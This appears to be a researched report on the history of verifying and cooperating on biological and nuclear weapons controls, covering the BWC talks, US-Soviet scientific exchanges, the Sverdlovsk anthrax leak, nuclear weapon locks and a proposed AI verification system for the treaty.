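| Converting a civilian site | Often needs special equipment and leaves chemical traces | Can take days or weeks, and staff can sterilise the equipment afterwards |
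| What inspectors can measure | Quantities of listed chemicals | Quantities mean little, because stocks can be regrown |

Chemical plants can also be dual-use, but for economic reasons relatively few of them make the main ingredients. Governments could therefore require every such plant to be declared and regularly inspected. If inspectors or spies found an undeclared one, that alone would raise questions. Mahley said that doing the same in biology would take an organisation so large, and staff with such rare skills, that no government in the talks was willing to consider it.

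The law also differs, because the BWC permits work with dangerous pathogens for peaceful purposes. The same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) concludes that accounting for materials, as nuclear inspectors do, cannot work for this treaty.

Politics also helped the chemical treaty. The United States and Russia had large chemical stockpiles to destroy, which gave inspectors something definite to count. The American chemical industry had helped negotiators work out inspection rules and supported the result, whereas American drug companies opposed routine visits under the BWC. If the drug companies had been as willing, the secrecy objection would have been much weaker, but inspectors would still have had trouble finding hidden weapons work.

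### When rivals did visit each other

While diplomats in Geneva discussed possible visits, Britain, the United States and Russia were already making them. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they saw chambers apparently built for testing explosive devices that spread germs. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a scientist let slip that the staff worked with smallpox virus, which international agreement restricted to one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The Soviet hosts denied any offensive programme. A Soviet team visited American sites in return that December.

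In September 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, the three governments agreed on what became known as the trilateral process. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling and interviews. Visits to military sites would follow once the parties had agreed on rules.

British and American teams visited production plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk in late 1993 and early 1994. They found far more capacity than civilian work seemed to need and, at Pokrov, reinforced bunkers. Russian teams then visited sites in the West, including the American animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, a vaccine plant in Britain, and facilities connected with the drug company Pfizer.

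The visits ended in early 1994. The three governments could not agree on rules for military sites, where Russia insisted on strict reciprocity and wanted access to Western military facilities, including some in other countries. British and American teams never got into the Russian defence ministry's own laboratories, where they had the most to learn. Britain and the United States were also working with Yeltsin's government on other issues, above all the security of the former Soviet nuclear arsenal, and did not press the matter hard enough to endanger that work.

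Western governments learned far more from the visits than from the yearly declarations. Bunkers and test chambers are hard to explain away, and junior staff sometimes answer questions that their directors would not. But the visitors already knew from a defector where to go and what to ask, and Russia's president had admitted the violation. Even with these advantages, they could not establish whether all the offensive work had stopped.

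### The second attempt

On the last day of the review conference that opened in November 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other delegations could agree only to adjourn for a year. From then on, the parties held annual meetings on less divisive subjects, such as national laws and laboratory safety. In 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, verification returned explicitly to the agenda for the first time in 20 years (Malygina, 2024).

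The group initially had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects. Littlewood and Lentzos sort its members into three camps. China, Iran and Russia want a single, legally binding agreement of the traditional kind. The United States, Britain and the European Union generally prefer to improve existing measures bit by bit. A large and varied set of countries is open to either approach or a mixture.

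Members of the traditional camp have different priorities. Iran cares most about technology transfer and sanctions. China wants to start by reviewing the work done in the 1990s. Russia has revived its old proposals for agreed definitions, lists of pathogens and equipment, and quantitative limits. Most Western governments reject these proposals because whether something is banned under the treaty depends on its purpose. Russia and China may sincerely want a binding agreement, but they also risk little by demanding one that they expect Washington to refuse.

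American policy had shifted somewhat by 2024. The United States suggested that the group consider making some of the yearly CBMs legally binding. That November, it joined six other countries in proposing a BWC implementation organisation, whose staff might make familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories. Littlewood and Lentzos called the proposal more concrete than anything else put forward in over two decades. It was still far more modest than the composite text, which would have provided for visits to many other kinds of site.

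Progress since then has been slow. UNODA reports that in December 2024 one state blocked a plan for a special conference to set up two new bodies, one to review science and the other to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. A year later the group again failed to finish its report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events. The remaining disputes included sanctions, how far the new bodies should depend on consensus, and who could pay into an assistance fund. On verification, the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any arrangement to treat all parties equally.

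Despite the high percentage, the draft would not introduce inspections, only another working group to discuss possible verification measures. Creating the two new bodies would achieve more, because the convention still had neither when the group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, The Brussels Times reports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process could collapse without a deal. The next review conference is due in 2027, and some delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better.

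### President Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was unexpected because the United States had rejected the protocol. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other parties to worry less about the details and use the political opening.

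The United States gave very few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Officials from four American departments spoke at a side event in Geneva that December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, listed ways in which AI might help, such as filling in and improving confidence-building measures (CBMs), flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it to AI. The speakers also sidestepped questions about how anyone would test an AI system or maintain confidence in it.

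Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a more specific version. Software would read declarations in several languages and compare them with publications, patents, budgets and purchasing records. It might flag a laboratory that had abruptly stopped publishing, or a jump in purchases linked to dangerous pathogens. A human analyst would check each lead, and the state concerned would have a chance to explain before anyone took the matter further.

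This approach avoids the problem that defeated the protocol, because nobody has to enter a laboratory. It might also help with Mahley's tens of thousands of sites, because software could screen them far faster than inspectors could visit them. It might find clues like the growth medium in Iraq, if the suppliers' records were available.

Software would have more trouble detecting a competent cheat. A laboratory that stops publishing may have started secret weapons work, lost its funding or moved into commercial research, and software cannot distinguish between these without information from inside. It would flag open countries most often because they publish most of the data. Most states also keep their confidence-building measure (CBM) returns closed to the public, so a system using only published returns would miss about two-thirds of them.

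Control of the system could be just as contentious. Russia and China are unlikely to accept accusations generated by American software, and Washington would probably not accept accusations generated by theirs. The Georgetown article proposes starting with a voluntary one-year trial, limited to public data and declarations, in which the organisers would publish summaries but not the code or models. Keeping the code private might make the system harder to fool, but rival governments would then have more difficulty checking it.

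## What did American and Soviet scientists manage to do together on dangerous diseases?

American and Soviet scientists began working together on disease in the 1950s, long before their governments discussed inspecting each other's laboratories. Their cooperation took three forms, with very different results. Campaigns against polio and smallpox saved huge numbers of lives. Private talks about biological weapons produced goodwill and some useful ideas, but also left leading American scientists believing a false story. Work on laboratory safety and security hardly existed until the Soviet Union collapsed.

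### Polio and smallpox

In 1956 three Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoli Smorodintsev, toured American laboratories. In Cincinnati they visited Albert Sabin, who was developing a polio vaccine from weakened live virus, and Sabin spent a month in the Soviet Union that June. Polio was spreading there, and the country needed a vaccine. Sabin needed to run a large trial abroad because he couldn't measure a new vaccine's effect in the United States, where millions of children had already had Jonas Salk's killed-virus vaccine. *Sabin Saves the Day* (Vargha, 2018) reports that the FBI and the State Department approved the exchange, although the Defense Department warned that the materials and research could help to make biological weapons.

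Smorodintsev began by vaccinating 67 children in 1957 and had reached 20,000 by 1958. Chumakov, who ran a polio institute in Moscow, asked Sabin for as much vaccine as possible and received enough for 300,000 children. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) reports that the Soviet health minister obstructed the large trials until Chumakov went over his head to the Kremlin. *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961) reports that about 15.2 million people took the vaccine in 1959 and 77.5 million in 1960. A representative of the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed that the trials were safe and the vaccine worked.

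Vargha writes that when the Hungarian paediatrician Domokos Boda went to Moscow to assess Sabin's polio vaccine, he met Soviet virologists who opposed it. Some even suspected an American scheme to destroy millions of Soviet children. But Soviet scientists could investigate that fear themselves by growing the virus in their own laboratories and testing the vaccine on a few dozen children first. They didn't have to rely on Sabin's word, and neither government had to open a sensitive site.

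The smallpox campaign was closer to coordination than to joint research. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO that the world eradicate the disease. Soviet scientists found a way to freeze-dry the vaccine so that it would survive harsh conditions, and their country produced it in vast quantities. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the campaign, which had eliminated smallpox by 1977. But in 1987 Gorbachev approved the plan to expand Soviet capacity to make smallpox as a weapon, so a government's help in eradicating a disease evidently did not show that it had given up the idea of using it.

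Later exchanges mostly avoided dangerous germs. Washington University's *Comrades in Science* notes that the health agreement the two governments signed in May 1972 began with cancer, heart disease and environmental health. These subjects mattered to both countries and had little to do with weapons.

Even ordinary exchanges carried some risk of spying. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the Soviet authorities had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to gather information outside their fields. But it also found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant share of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union, as the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) recounts. Politics did more damage to the exchanges than spying did. After Moscow exiled the dissident physicist Andrei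 Sakharov to Gorky, the academy suspended joint workshops from February 1980 until 1985. It made an exception for planned talks on arms control, which it considered too important to stop.

### The Moscow meeting of October 1986

Those talks began in January 1982. In 1986 the American academy added a working group on biological weapons. The group met a Soviet delegation in Moscow on 8–9 October, shortly after the BWC's second review conference and days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. The National Academy of Sciences' record (1986) shows that scientists from rival countries could agree on a lot, and that some of them knew very little.

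Joshua Lederberg, a molecular biologist who had advised the American government while it negotiated the BWC, led the visitors. His colleagues included the cancer researcher Paul Marks, the biologist Alexander Rich, the political scientist John Steinbruner and two specialists in medicine and infectious disease. Evgeniy Sverdlov, a biochemist, led the Soviet side, which consisted mostly of prominent civilian scientists. They said privately that they had first been briefed on the treaty's review conference to prepare for the meeting. An official from the defence ministry also attended but, according to a memo by Lederberg (1986), said nothing. The director of the host institute, Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had promoted the Soviet weapons programme, sent his regrets.

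The two delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons were extremely dangerous and had no rational military use for a superpower. They also agreed that both countries had an interest in keeping such weapons away from third parties. Rich pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union already had weapons of mass destruction, so they had much to lose if other countries acquired them.

The agreement on third parties was probably sincere, and it may have accurately described both governments' interests. A state with a secret weapons programme still has good reason to keep the weapons from everyone else. But no one could have told from the agreement that the Soviet government was itself spending heavily on weapons that its own scientists had just called useless.

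Lederberg then set out four difficulties in controlling biological weapons:

- Definition: the treaty allows defensive work, such as making vaccines and testing likely agents to find countermeasures. A banned production plant might be hardly bigger than a permitted research laboratory. Lederberg thought this could be a worse problem than verification.
- Verification: satellites and other remote methods were of limited use, so states would have to cooperate in checking each other. That required some mutual confidence, which in turn depended on checking.
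- Fast-moving science: biotechnology would eventually make agents easier to target and control, which matters more to armed forces than lethality. Industry was also building large plants that could serve either purpose.
- Breakout: a country could keep its promises for years and then rapidly convert its civilian knowledge and factories to making weapons.

Steinbruner added that medicine, rather than the military, was driving the research, so governments couldn't limit the technology as they had limited missile defences. They would have to judge intentions and watch for techniques passing to the armed forces. Lederberg suggested treating secrecy as a warning sign, since any large conversion to military use would happen in secret. The test is reasonable but imperfect, because it would also have cast suspicion on the secret American biodefence projects that came to light in 2001.

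A Soviet political scientist raised American press reports about rising Pentagon spending on biological research. Lederberg confirmed that spending was about $40 million in 1986 and said that much less was publicly known about Soviet work, which encouraged Americans to assume the worst. He feared that each side would respond to the other's suspected research with more of its own, while both stayed within the letter of the treaty.

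For joint projects, the Americans wanted great medical benefit and a fair exchange, with both sides contributing equally. The Soviet scientists also wanted humanitarian value, but they put more weight on prestige and on attracting first-rate researchers. Everyone wanted projects that were likely to succeed. The delegations came up with five topics:

- the structure of the human genome;
- cell development in cancer;
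- vaccines;
- genetic engineering of plants, partly to help poorer countries;
- genetic mutations caused by the environment.

Vaccine research was the topic most relevant to biological weapons, because it uses many of the same skills. Lederberg noticed that his Soviet hosts were far more interested in joint research than in arms control. One of them said that Washington should relax its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology as a first step towards confidence. The Soviet side had practical reasons for wanting contact, but its interest in peace may still have been sincere.

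Sverdlov made the best case for contact between the scientists. He said that if he knew Rich and his work well, he could discount an allegation that Rich was developing biological weapons, but that without such knowledge he could not evaluate it.

### A false account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The meeting also showed how that argument could fail. In April 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. That October, a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany alleged that an explosion in a military factory had released deadly bacteria and killed as many as a thousand people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials had complained for years that Moscow would not explain the outbreak properly.

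On the second day in Moscow, V. N. Nikiforov, a physician who had treated the victims, lectured for two hours and showed slides of autopsies. The next morning he and a colleague, Olga Yampolskaya, answered questions for another two hours. *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya* (Rusten, 1986) records what they said. Nikiforov described 79 cases of intestinal anthrax, with 15 survivors, and 17 cases of skin anthrax. He insisted that there had been no soldiers in the hospital, "not even one policeman". When Lederberg showed the doctors an American newspaper's account of an accident at a weapons plant, Nikiforov compared it to a radio report he had once heard of his own death in a cholera epidemic.

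Some details didn't fit the meat story well. Yampolskaya's list of victims by age included only one child, and Nikiforov recalled about ten families with more than one case. One might have expected contaminated meat to make more children ill, and more people in the same household. These details were good reasons to ask where the victims had been when they were infected, though they didn't prove that the anthrax had spread through the air.

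The two doctors couldn't answer that. They had treated patients, while another official, Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, had investigated the source. He had died shortly before the meeting. Yampolskaya said she had learned his findings only that August, when he presented them to Matthew Meselson, an American biologist visiting Moscow. Nikiforov had not kept the strain, and neither doctor had the detailed case records.

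Lederberg wrote on 12 October that he had "very little doubt" the doctors had been describing their experience of intestinal anthrax. He advised the American government to stop citing the epidemic as evidence of a treaty violation, because the claim would discredit the United States and make its concern look like propaganda. But he did not accept everything he had heard. He treated the military site near Sverdlovsk as a separate question, and suggested testing Soviet openness by asking for some form of inspection there.

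Russian and American researchers later spent two years interviewing survivors and studying Russian public health records. They concluded that spores had escaped from a covert military laboratory and killed 68 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* attributes the leak to a failed filter. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the spores spread across the south of the city on 2 April and that 18 workers at one ceramics factory had died little more than a week later.

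Nikiforov's figures imply 64 deaths, which is close to the later count. The émigré newspaper's figure was far too high, but the newspaper was right that the bacteria had come from a military site, and the doctors were wrong about the cause.

It isn't clear whether the doctors were lying or had themselves been deceived, and a visitor would have had trouble telling the difference. A misinformed witness may be more convincing than a liar, because he is sincere and knows a great deal about the part he saw. A government that wants to mislead a rival therefore has good reason to send honest specialists and control what they know.

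Sverdlov's argument works best when a scientist is describing work he has done or seen himself. Knowing Rich might have helped Sverdlov judge an accusation against Rich's own laboratory. But he would have learned little from it about a secret programme elsewhere in the United States, and it might have made him too quick to dismiss claims of one. The researchers who eventually found the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak relied on survivors and records as well as doctors. Lederberg had sensibly recommended interviewing some survivors and their families, but the Soviet government still controlled access to them.

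### Little work on safety before 1991

The accident at Sverdlovsk was partly a failure of laboratory safety, and the Americans might have had useful advice about that. But the Soviet government could hardly have asked for help with the laboratory's filters without revealing what the laboratory did. It most wanted to hide the places where an accident would be most dangerous.

The academies continued their talks in London in April 1989, where the Americans proposed sorting pathogens into three categories and limiting how much of each a laboratory could hold. The two sides quickly sorted the known agents. When they met again in Moscow that October, a Soviet colonel objected that the scheme could allow as much as 500 tons of anthrax. The delegations referred the limits to a technical group, the National Academy of Sciences (1989) reports. This was useful work on the definition problem, and it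 required neither side to reveal secrets.

The scientists made less progress on other countries' biological weapons programs, a subject on which they supposedly agreed. Soviet participants asked which countries the Americans suspected of pursuing such weapons. Lederberg declined to answer, saying that governments should discuss it. A list of suspects would have been useful for joint action, but it might also have revealed what American intelligence knew.

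The next day the Americans visited a military medical institute in Leningrad. No foreigner had ever been there, and permission had come at the last minute from the chief of the Soviet general staff. The hosts described their safety measures, which included sealed glove boxes, blood tests for staff and unannounced checks, and showed the visitors a high-containment laboratory. They insisted on a collaboration agreement with the American army's infectious-disease institute before they would share details of experiments in which people had inhaled a vaccine virus.

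The visit lasted four hours instead of the planned two and became friendlier as it went on, but it was a tour and a conversation, not a programme to make laboratories safer. Pasechnik, whose weapons institute was in the same city, defected that year.

### What changed after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union collapsed, research there lost much of its secrecy and most of its funding. Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to hostile states or terrorists. Scientists in both countries also worried that valuable civilian research would disappear. Starting in 1994, the US government paid for joint biological research to keep Russian experts in peaceful work.

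The academies' contacts helped lead the US Defense Department to ask the American academy in 1995 to design a larger programme with scientists from the former Soviet weapons complex. The National Academy of Sciences' *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (1997) recommended a five-year Pathogens Initiative that would begin with research on diseases such as anthrax, plague and viral haemorrhagic fevers, and lead to a permanent partnership between the two countries.

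The academy began with six pilot projects at two former weapons institutes, Vector and Obolensk. Vector's four projects received $55,000 each, for work on hepatitis C, the monkeypox genome, hantaviruses and a test for a parasitic infection. At Obolensk, one project received $138,000 for research on tuberculosis and related infections, and the other received $61,500 to study the immune response to a bacterial protein. The institutes received about $420,000 in total, a small sum for regular contact with people Western scientists had rarely been able to meet.

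The full initiative would eventually have started 15 three-year projects a year, each with an average of ten full-time Russian specialists. That would have meant 45 projects running at once, with about 450 specialists. Biopreparat alone had once employed some 30,000 people, though many were not researchers.

American funding came with conditions. For each project, the two sides would agree on what work was legitimate and on access to buildings, staff and information, and they would publish the results where possible. The International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded by the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia, could pay researchers directly so that managers could not divert the money. The planners also wanted to reject any project whose risk of helping an offensive programme outweighed its benefits.

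These conditions gave Western scientists a better view of Russian laboratories than earlier exchanges had, but the National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that even the closest collaboration could not prove all the research was peaceful. Its committee never managed to meet specialists from the Russian defence ministry, and British and American teams had also failed to get into the ministry's laboratories during the trilateral visits. The scientists willing to cooperate were not necessarily the ones Washington had most reason to worry about.

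The National Research Council's *Biological Science and Biotechnology in Russia* (2006) describes hundreds of US-Russian projects over the preceding decade, as well as better safety and security at sites that stored dangerous strains. Russian scientists at Obolensk and the US Department of Agriculture developed natural proteins that killed a common food-poisoning bacterium in poultry. In 2003 the two countries were also cooperating on smallpox vaccines and treatments. By the mid-2000s, the United States was budgeting about $40 million a year for joint biological programmes.

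Mistrust continued to get in the way. In March 2003, one young Russian specialist applied for a visa to train at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. American officials gave her the visa 11 months later, after her grant had expired, and she had to leave so quickly that she couldn't bring the samples she needed.

### Why the programmes ended

A joint American and Russian committee reviewed the two countries' cooperation in the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). It estimated that American and Russian organisations had spent more than $1 billion on it since the mid-1990s, with the American side covering most of the direct costs. Thousands of Russian life scientists and hundreds of Americans had taken part. The committee credited the work with preserving important parts of Russian science, improving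 safety and disease surveillance, and sometimes sharply reducing suspicion between people who worked together.

Locks, safety equipment and scientific papers can be counted, but the claim that the cooperation prevented the spread of weapons is plausible and hard to test. Nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their expertise if the programmes hadn't existed, and the reviewers came from the academies that had helped to promote the cooperation.

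By 2013 Russia was ending its part in the three main channels for cooperation: the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, American foreign aid and the Moscow science centre. The United States had already been cutting its spending in Russia and moving money to other regions, while Russia had been slow to start paying its promised share. Both governments also judged that Russia could now protect its own biological materials, and decided to end most of the work they had justified on security grounds. The committee thought a further decline in funding would be a serious mistake and wanted the two countries to keep working together as partners in science and health.

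The programme's end was partly a sign of success, because Russia needed less help securing its laboratories and paying its scientists. It also showed how much the programme had depended on Russia's weakness in the 1990s, when foreign money could buy access to laboratories that had been closed to outsiders for decades. The United States and China have no comparable leverage over each other's AI laboratories, so a similar programme between them would need to offer both sides a benefit other than emergency aid.

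## Why was some nuclear safety technology shared with rivals and some withheld?

In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about a way to lock nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it refused to help China with more advanced locks, and it later withheld them from Pakistan, even though an unauthorised launch by either country could have killed huge numbers of people. Locks are a good test of how far rivals will help each other, because they make a disaster less likely without making a weapon more powerful.

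### How the locks work

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an enabling code. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists PALs among the measures that prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The people guarding a weapon don't normally know the code. They receive it with the order to use the weapon, so a thief or a mutinous officer could have a working weapon and still be unable to set it off.

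The earliest versions were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space where crews had to insert a component, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes came next. Trying all 10,000 possible codes would take only 28 hours at one guess every ten seconds. Someone who understood the wiring might not need the code, because they could connect the circuits around the lock.

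Later designs made both approaches much harder. With a six-digit code and a limit of, say, ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing the code. Engineers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon, and by 1964 they had shown they could make a weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with it. These improvements made the lock part of the warhead, so it became hard to explain how an advanced PAL works without revealing something about how the warhead fires.

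The United States first wanted permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, to keep its allies from using American weapons without permission. Congressional inspectors in Germany and Turkey found nuclear-armed aircraft ready on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

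According to the National Security Archive, American officials feared that an ally might seize a nuclear weapon or that someone psychotic might try to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans were under way for permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use. In a White House memorandum of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, he committed the government to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

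### Why Washington wanted Moscow to have them

Each government was safer if the other also had locks on its nuclear weapons. Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile without permission. If one had, Washington would have had only minutes to work out whether the attack was deliberate, and might have retaliated anyway.

The Soviet Union could do little harm with the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons. A lock does not increase a warhead's yield or a missile's range, and Soviet leaders could still have ordered an attack. There was also little need to verify that the locks were fitted, because a government that only pretended to fit them would mostly have endangered itself.

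But a government can know about locks for years without making full use of them. In 1974 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, discovered that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared the real codes would be unavailable in a crisis. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not fully address whether the codes had been set to zeros. Neither Moscow nor Washington could have told from outside whether the other's locks were effective.

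### Four cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases in a 2024 study of when the United States shares nuclear safety and security technology.

| Country | Years | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The basic idea of a coded lock | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Advanced PALs | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Advanced PALs and simpler security aid | Complex devices withheld |
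| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Shared |

The United States shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, but not the hardware. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in December 1962, and Moscow eventually had coded locks of its own. After the Soviet collapse, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not operate the weapons, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. McNaughton's speech may not deserve much of the credit for the Soviet locks, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about rogue officers.

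China asked for information about PALs in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused because it thought an answer would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did some joint work on protecting nuclear materials later in the decade, but it ended amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead secrets.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one. The officials considered sharing permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. The United States instead spent about $100 million between 2001 and 2007 on helicopters, night-vision equipment, radiation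 detectors and training. Pakistan is thought to have developed its own PALs.

The United States shared much more with Russia. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, and in December 1994 the governments signed an agreement to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads. Joint technical work on systems far more complicated than a combination lock continued for years.

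### Why complexity might matter

Ding argues that countries can share a simple device by sharing only the idea behind it. Once Soviet engineers knew that American weapons had coded locks and what the locks were for, they could design their own without seeing American drawings or showing the Americans a Soviet warhead.

Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with practitioners because documents can't convey it. An engineer who installs an advanced PAL has to fit it to a particular warhead without making the warhead less reliable. To give useful advice, a foreign expert would need to know how that warhead works, and the advice might reveal how the expert's own country solved the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's conclusion that sharing the more complex technologies takes robust technical cooperation and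 a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Regular contact between engineers can supply both the know-how and the trust. It gives each side time to learn what the other will ask for and whether it keeps to agreed limits. The trust has to be mutual. American officials were afraid of what Chinese designers might learn, and Pakistani officials feared that American designers might install something unwanted.

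The United States found a partial way around the problem with France in the early 1970s. French scientists described their work on PALs, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" revealed relatively little about American weapons, but France had to reveal a good deal about its own. That is a lot to ask even of an ally, and a rival would probably refuse.

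The Chinese case shows that contact in one area may not produce enough trust to cooperate in another. American and Chinese scientists began cooperating after the political opening of the early 1970s, and work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon followed. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer and "eager to learn". These contacts did not persuade the US government to discuss the insides of its warheads.

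They did make other work possible. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. One of its main subjects was security against nuclear and radiological terrorism, which the two sides could discuss without explaining their weapons. In 2016 the two governments also opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, but that experts from both countries met at the centre on 28–29 July 2026. That dialogue maintains some relationships, but it is much more limited than engineers working together every month.

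### Other explanations

Perhaps the United States withheld technology when sharing it might have helped nuclear weapons spread. This explanation fits Pakistan well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear powers. Pakistan isn't one of them, so helping it manage its weapons might have looked like accepting those weapons.

The same argument is much weaker for China, which is one of the five. It had possessed nuclear weapons since 1964, and American officials worried that it would build better ones. Legal restrictions also did not always prevent sharing, since American officials devised negative guidance for France partly to get around them.

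Domestic politics is a more serious alternative to Ding's explanation. By 1999 Congress was investigating alleged Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories, and any president who offered China help with its warheads would have faced an outcry. The scandal can't explain the original refusal, which came years earlier, but American politicians had been hostile to Beijing since the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Political hostility also tends to end contact between engineers, so a refusal that seems due to a lack of trust may be due to politics.

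The Soviet case helps to separate the two. The superpowers went through crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1961 and 1963, and few foreign governments were less popular in Washington than the Soviet one, but the United States still shared the idea. As Ding's theory would predict, hostility doesn't seem to have been enough to stop the transfer of a simple idea.

The contrast between China and Russia is harder to interpret. Russia's weapons designers had decades of experience and less to gain from seeing American methods. Russia was also poor, and Washington feared that Russian warheads would go missing. Any of these differences could explain why Russia received complex technology and China did not, even if tacit knowledge had been irrelevant. Four cases are too few to rule them out. A case in which one rival gave another a complex device without much prior contact, or refused to describe a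 simple one, would help show whether tacit knowledge mattered.

### Could safer weapons be more dangerous?

A country with better locks on its nuclear weapons may feel able to deploy more of them, put them closer to an enemy or keep them ready to fire. If so, a government that helps its rival with safety could face a larger threat.

The American experience gives this some support. Kennedy had halted weapons shipments to NATO allies because he was worried about control, and PALs eased much of that worry. The American armed forces had resisted the locks, partly because a malfunction could disable weapons in a crisis. They accepted them after realising that locks would let them disperse weapons more widely in Europe, making it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all.

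More weapons don't necessarily mean more risk, though. Suppose a country deploys 100 weapons, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, so the total risk is about 1% a year. If locks cut the risk per weapon by 90%, the country would have to deploy 1,000 weapons before the total risk returned to about 1%.

This calculation covers only the danger that locks address. Locks don't stop a leader from ordering an attack because of a false alarm, and weapons that are ready to fire leave less time to discover the mistake. This danger could be greatest in a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, because its government might give up that safeguard once it had locks.

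A government considering such aid should therefore ask how the recipient is likely to change its deployments. That is hard to predict, and the Soviet case doesn't help much because Moscow was expanding its arsenal anyway. But the objection applies less to a country that already keeps many weapons ready to fire, since it has fewer restraints left to relax.

### What made nuclear diplomacy succeed

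Technical aid is only one kind of cooperation. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined three early Cold War negotiations over nuclear risks. He concluded that cooperation is more likely to begin and last under three conditions:

- neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other;
- leaders are willing to give up quick benefits for the sake of a long-term goal;
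- cheating is hard to conceal.

In the first case, in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev rejected the plan less than two hours after Eisenhower's speech. Cheating would have been obvious, because a government could cheat only by refusing a flight. But the Soviet Union already knew where most American bases were, while the United States knew much less about Soviet ones. Eisenhower also wanted a propaganda victory. The day before the speech, he asked the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, about inspecting large military sites but said nothing about flying over them.

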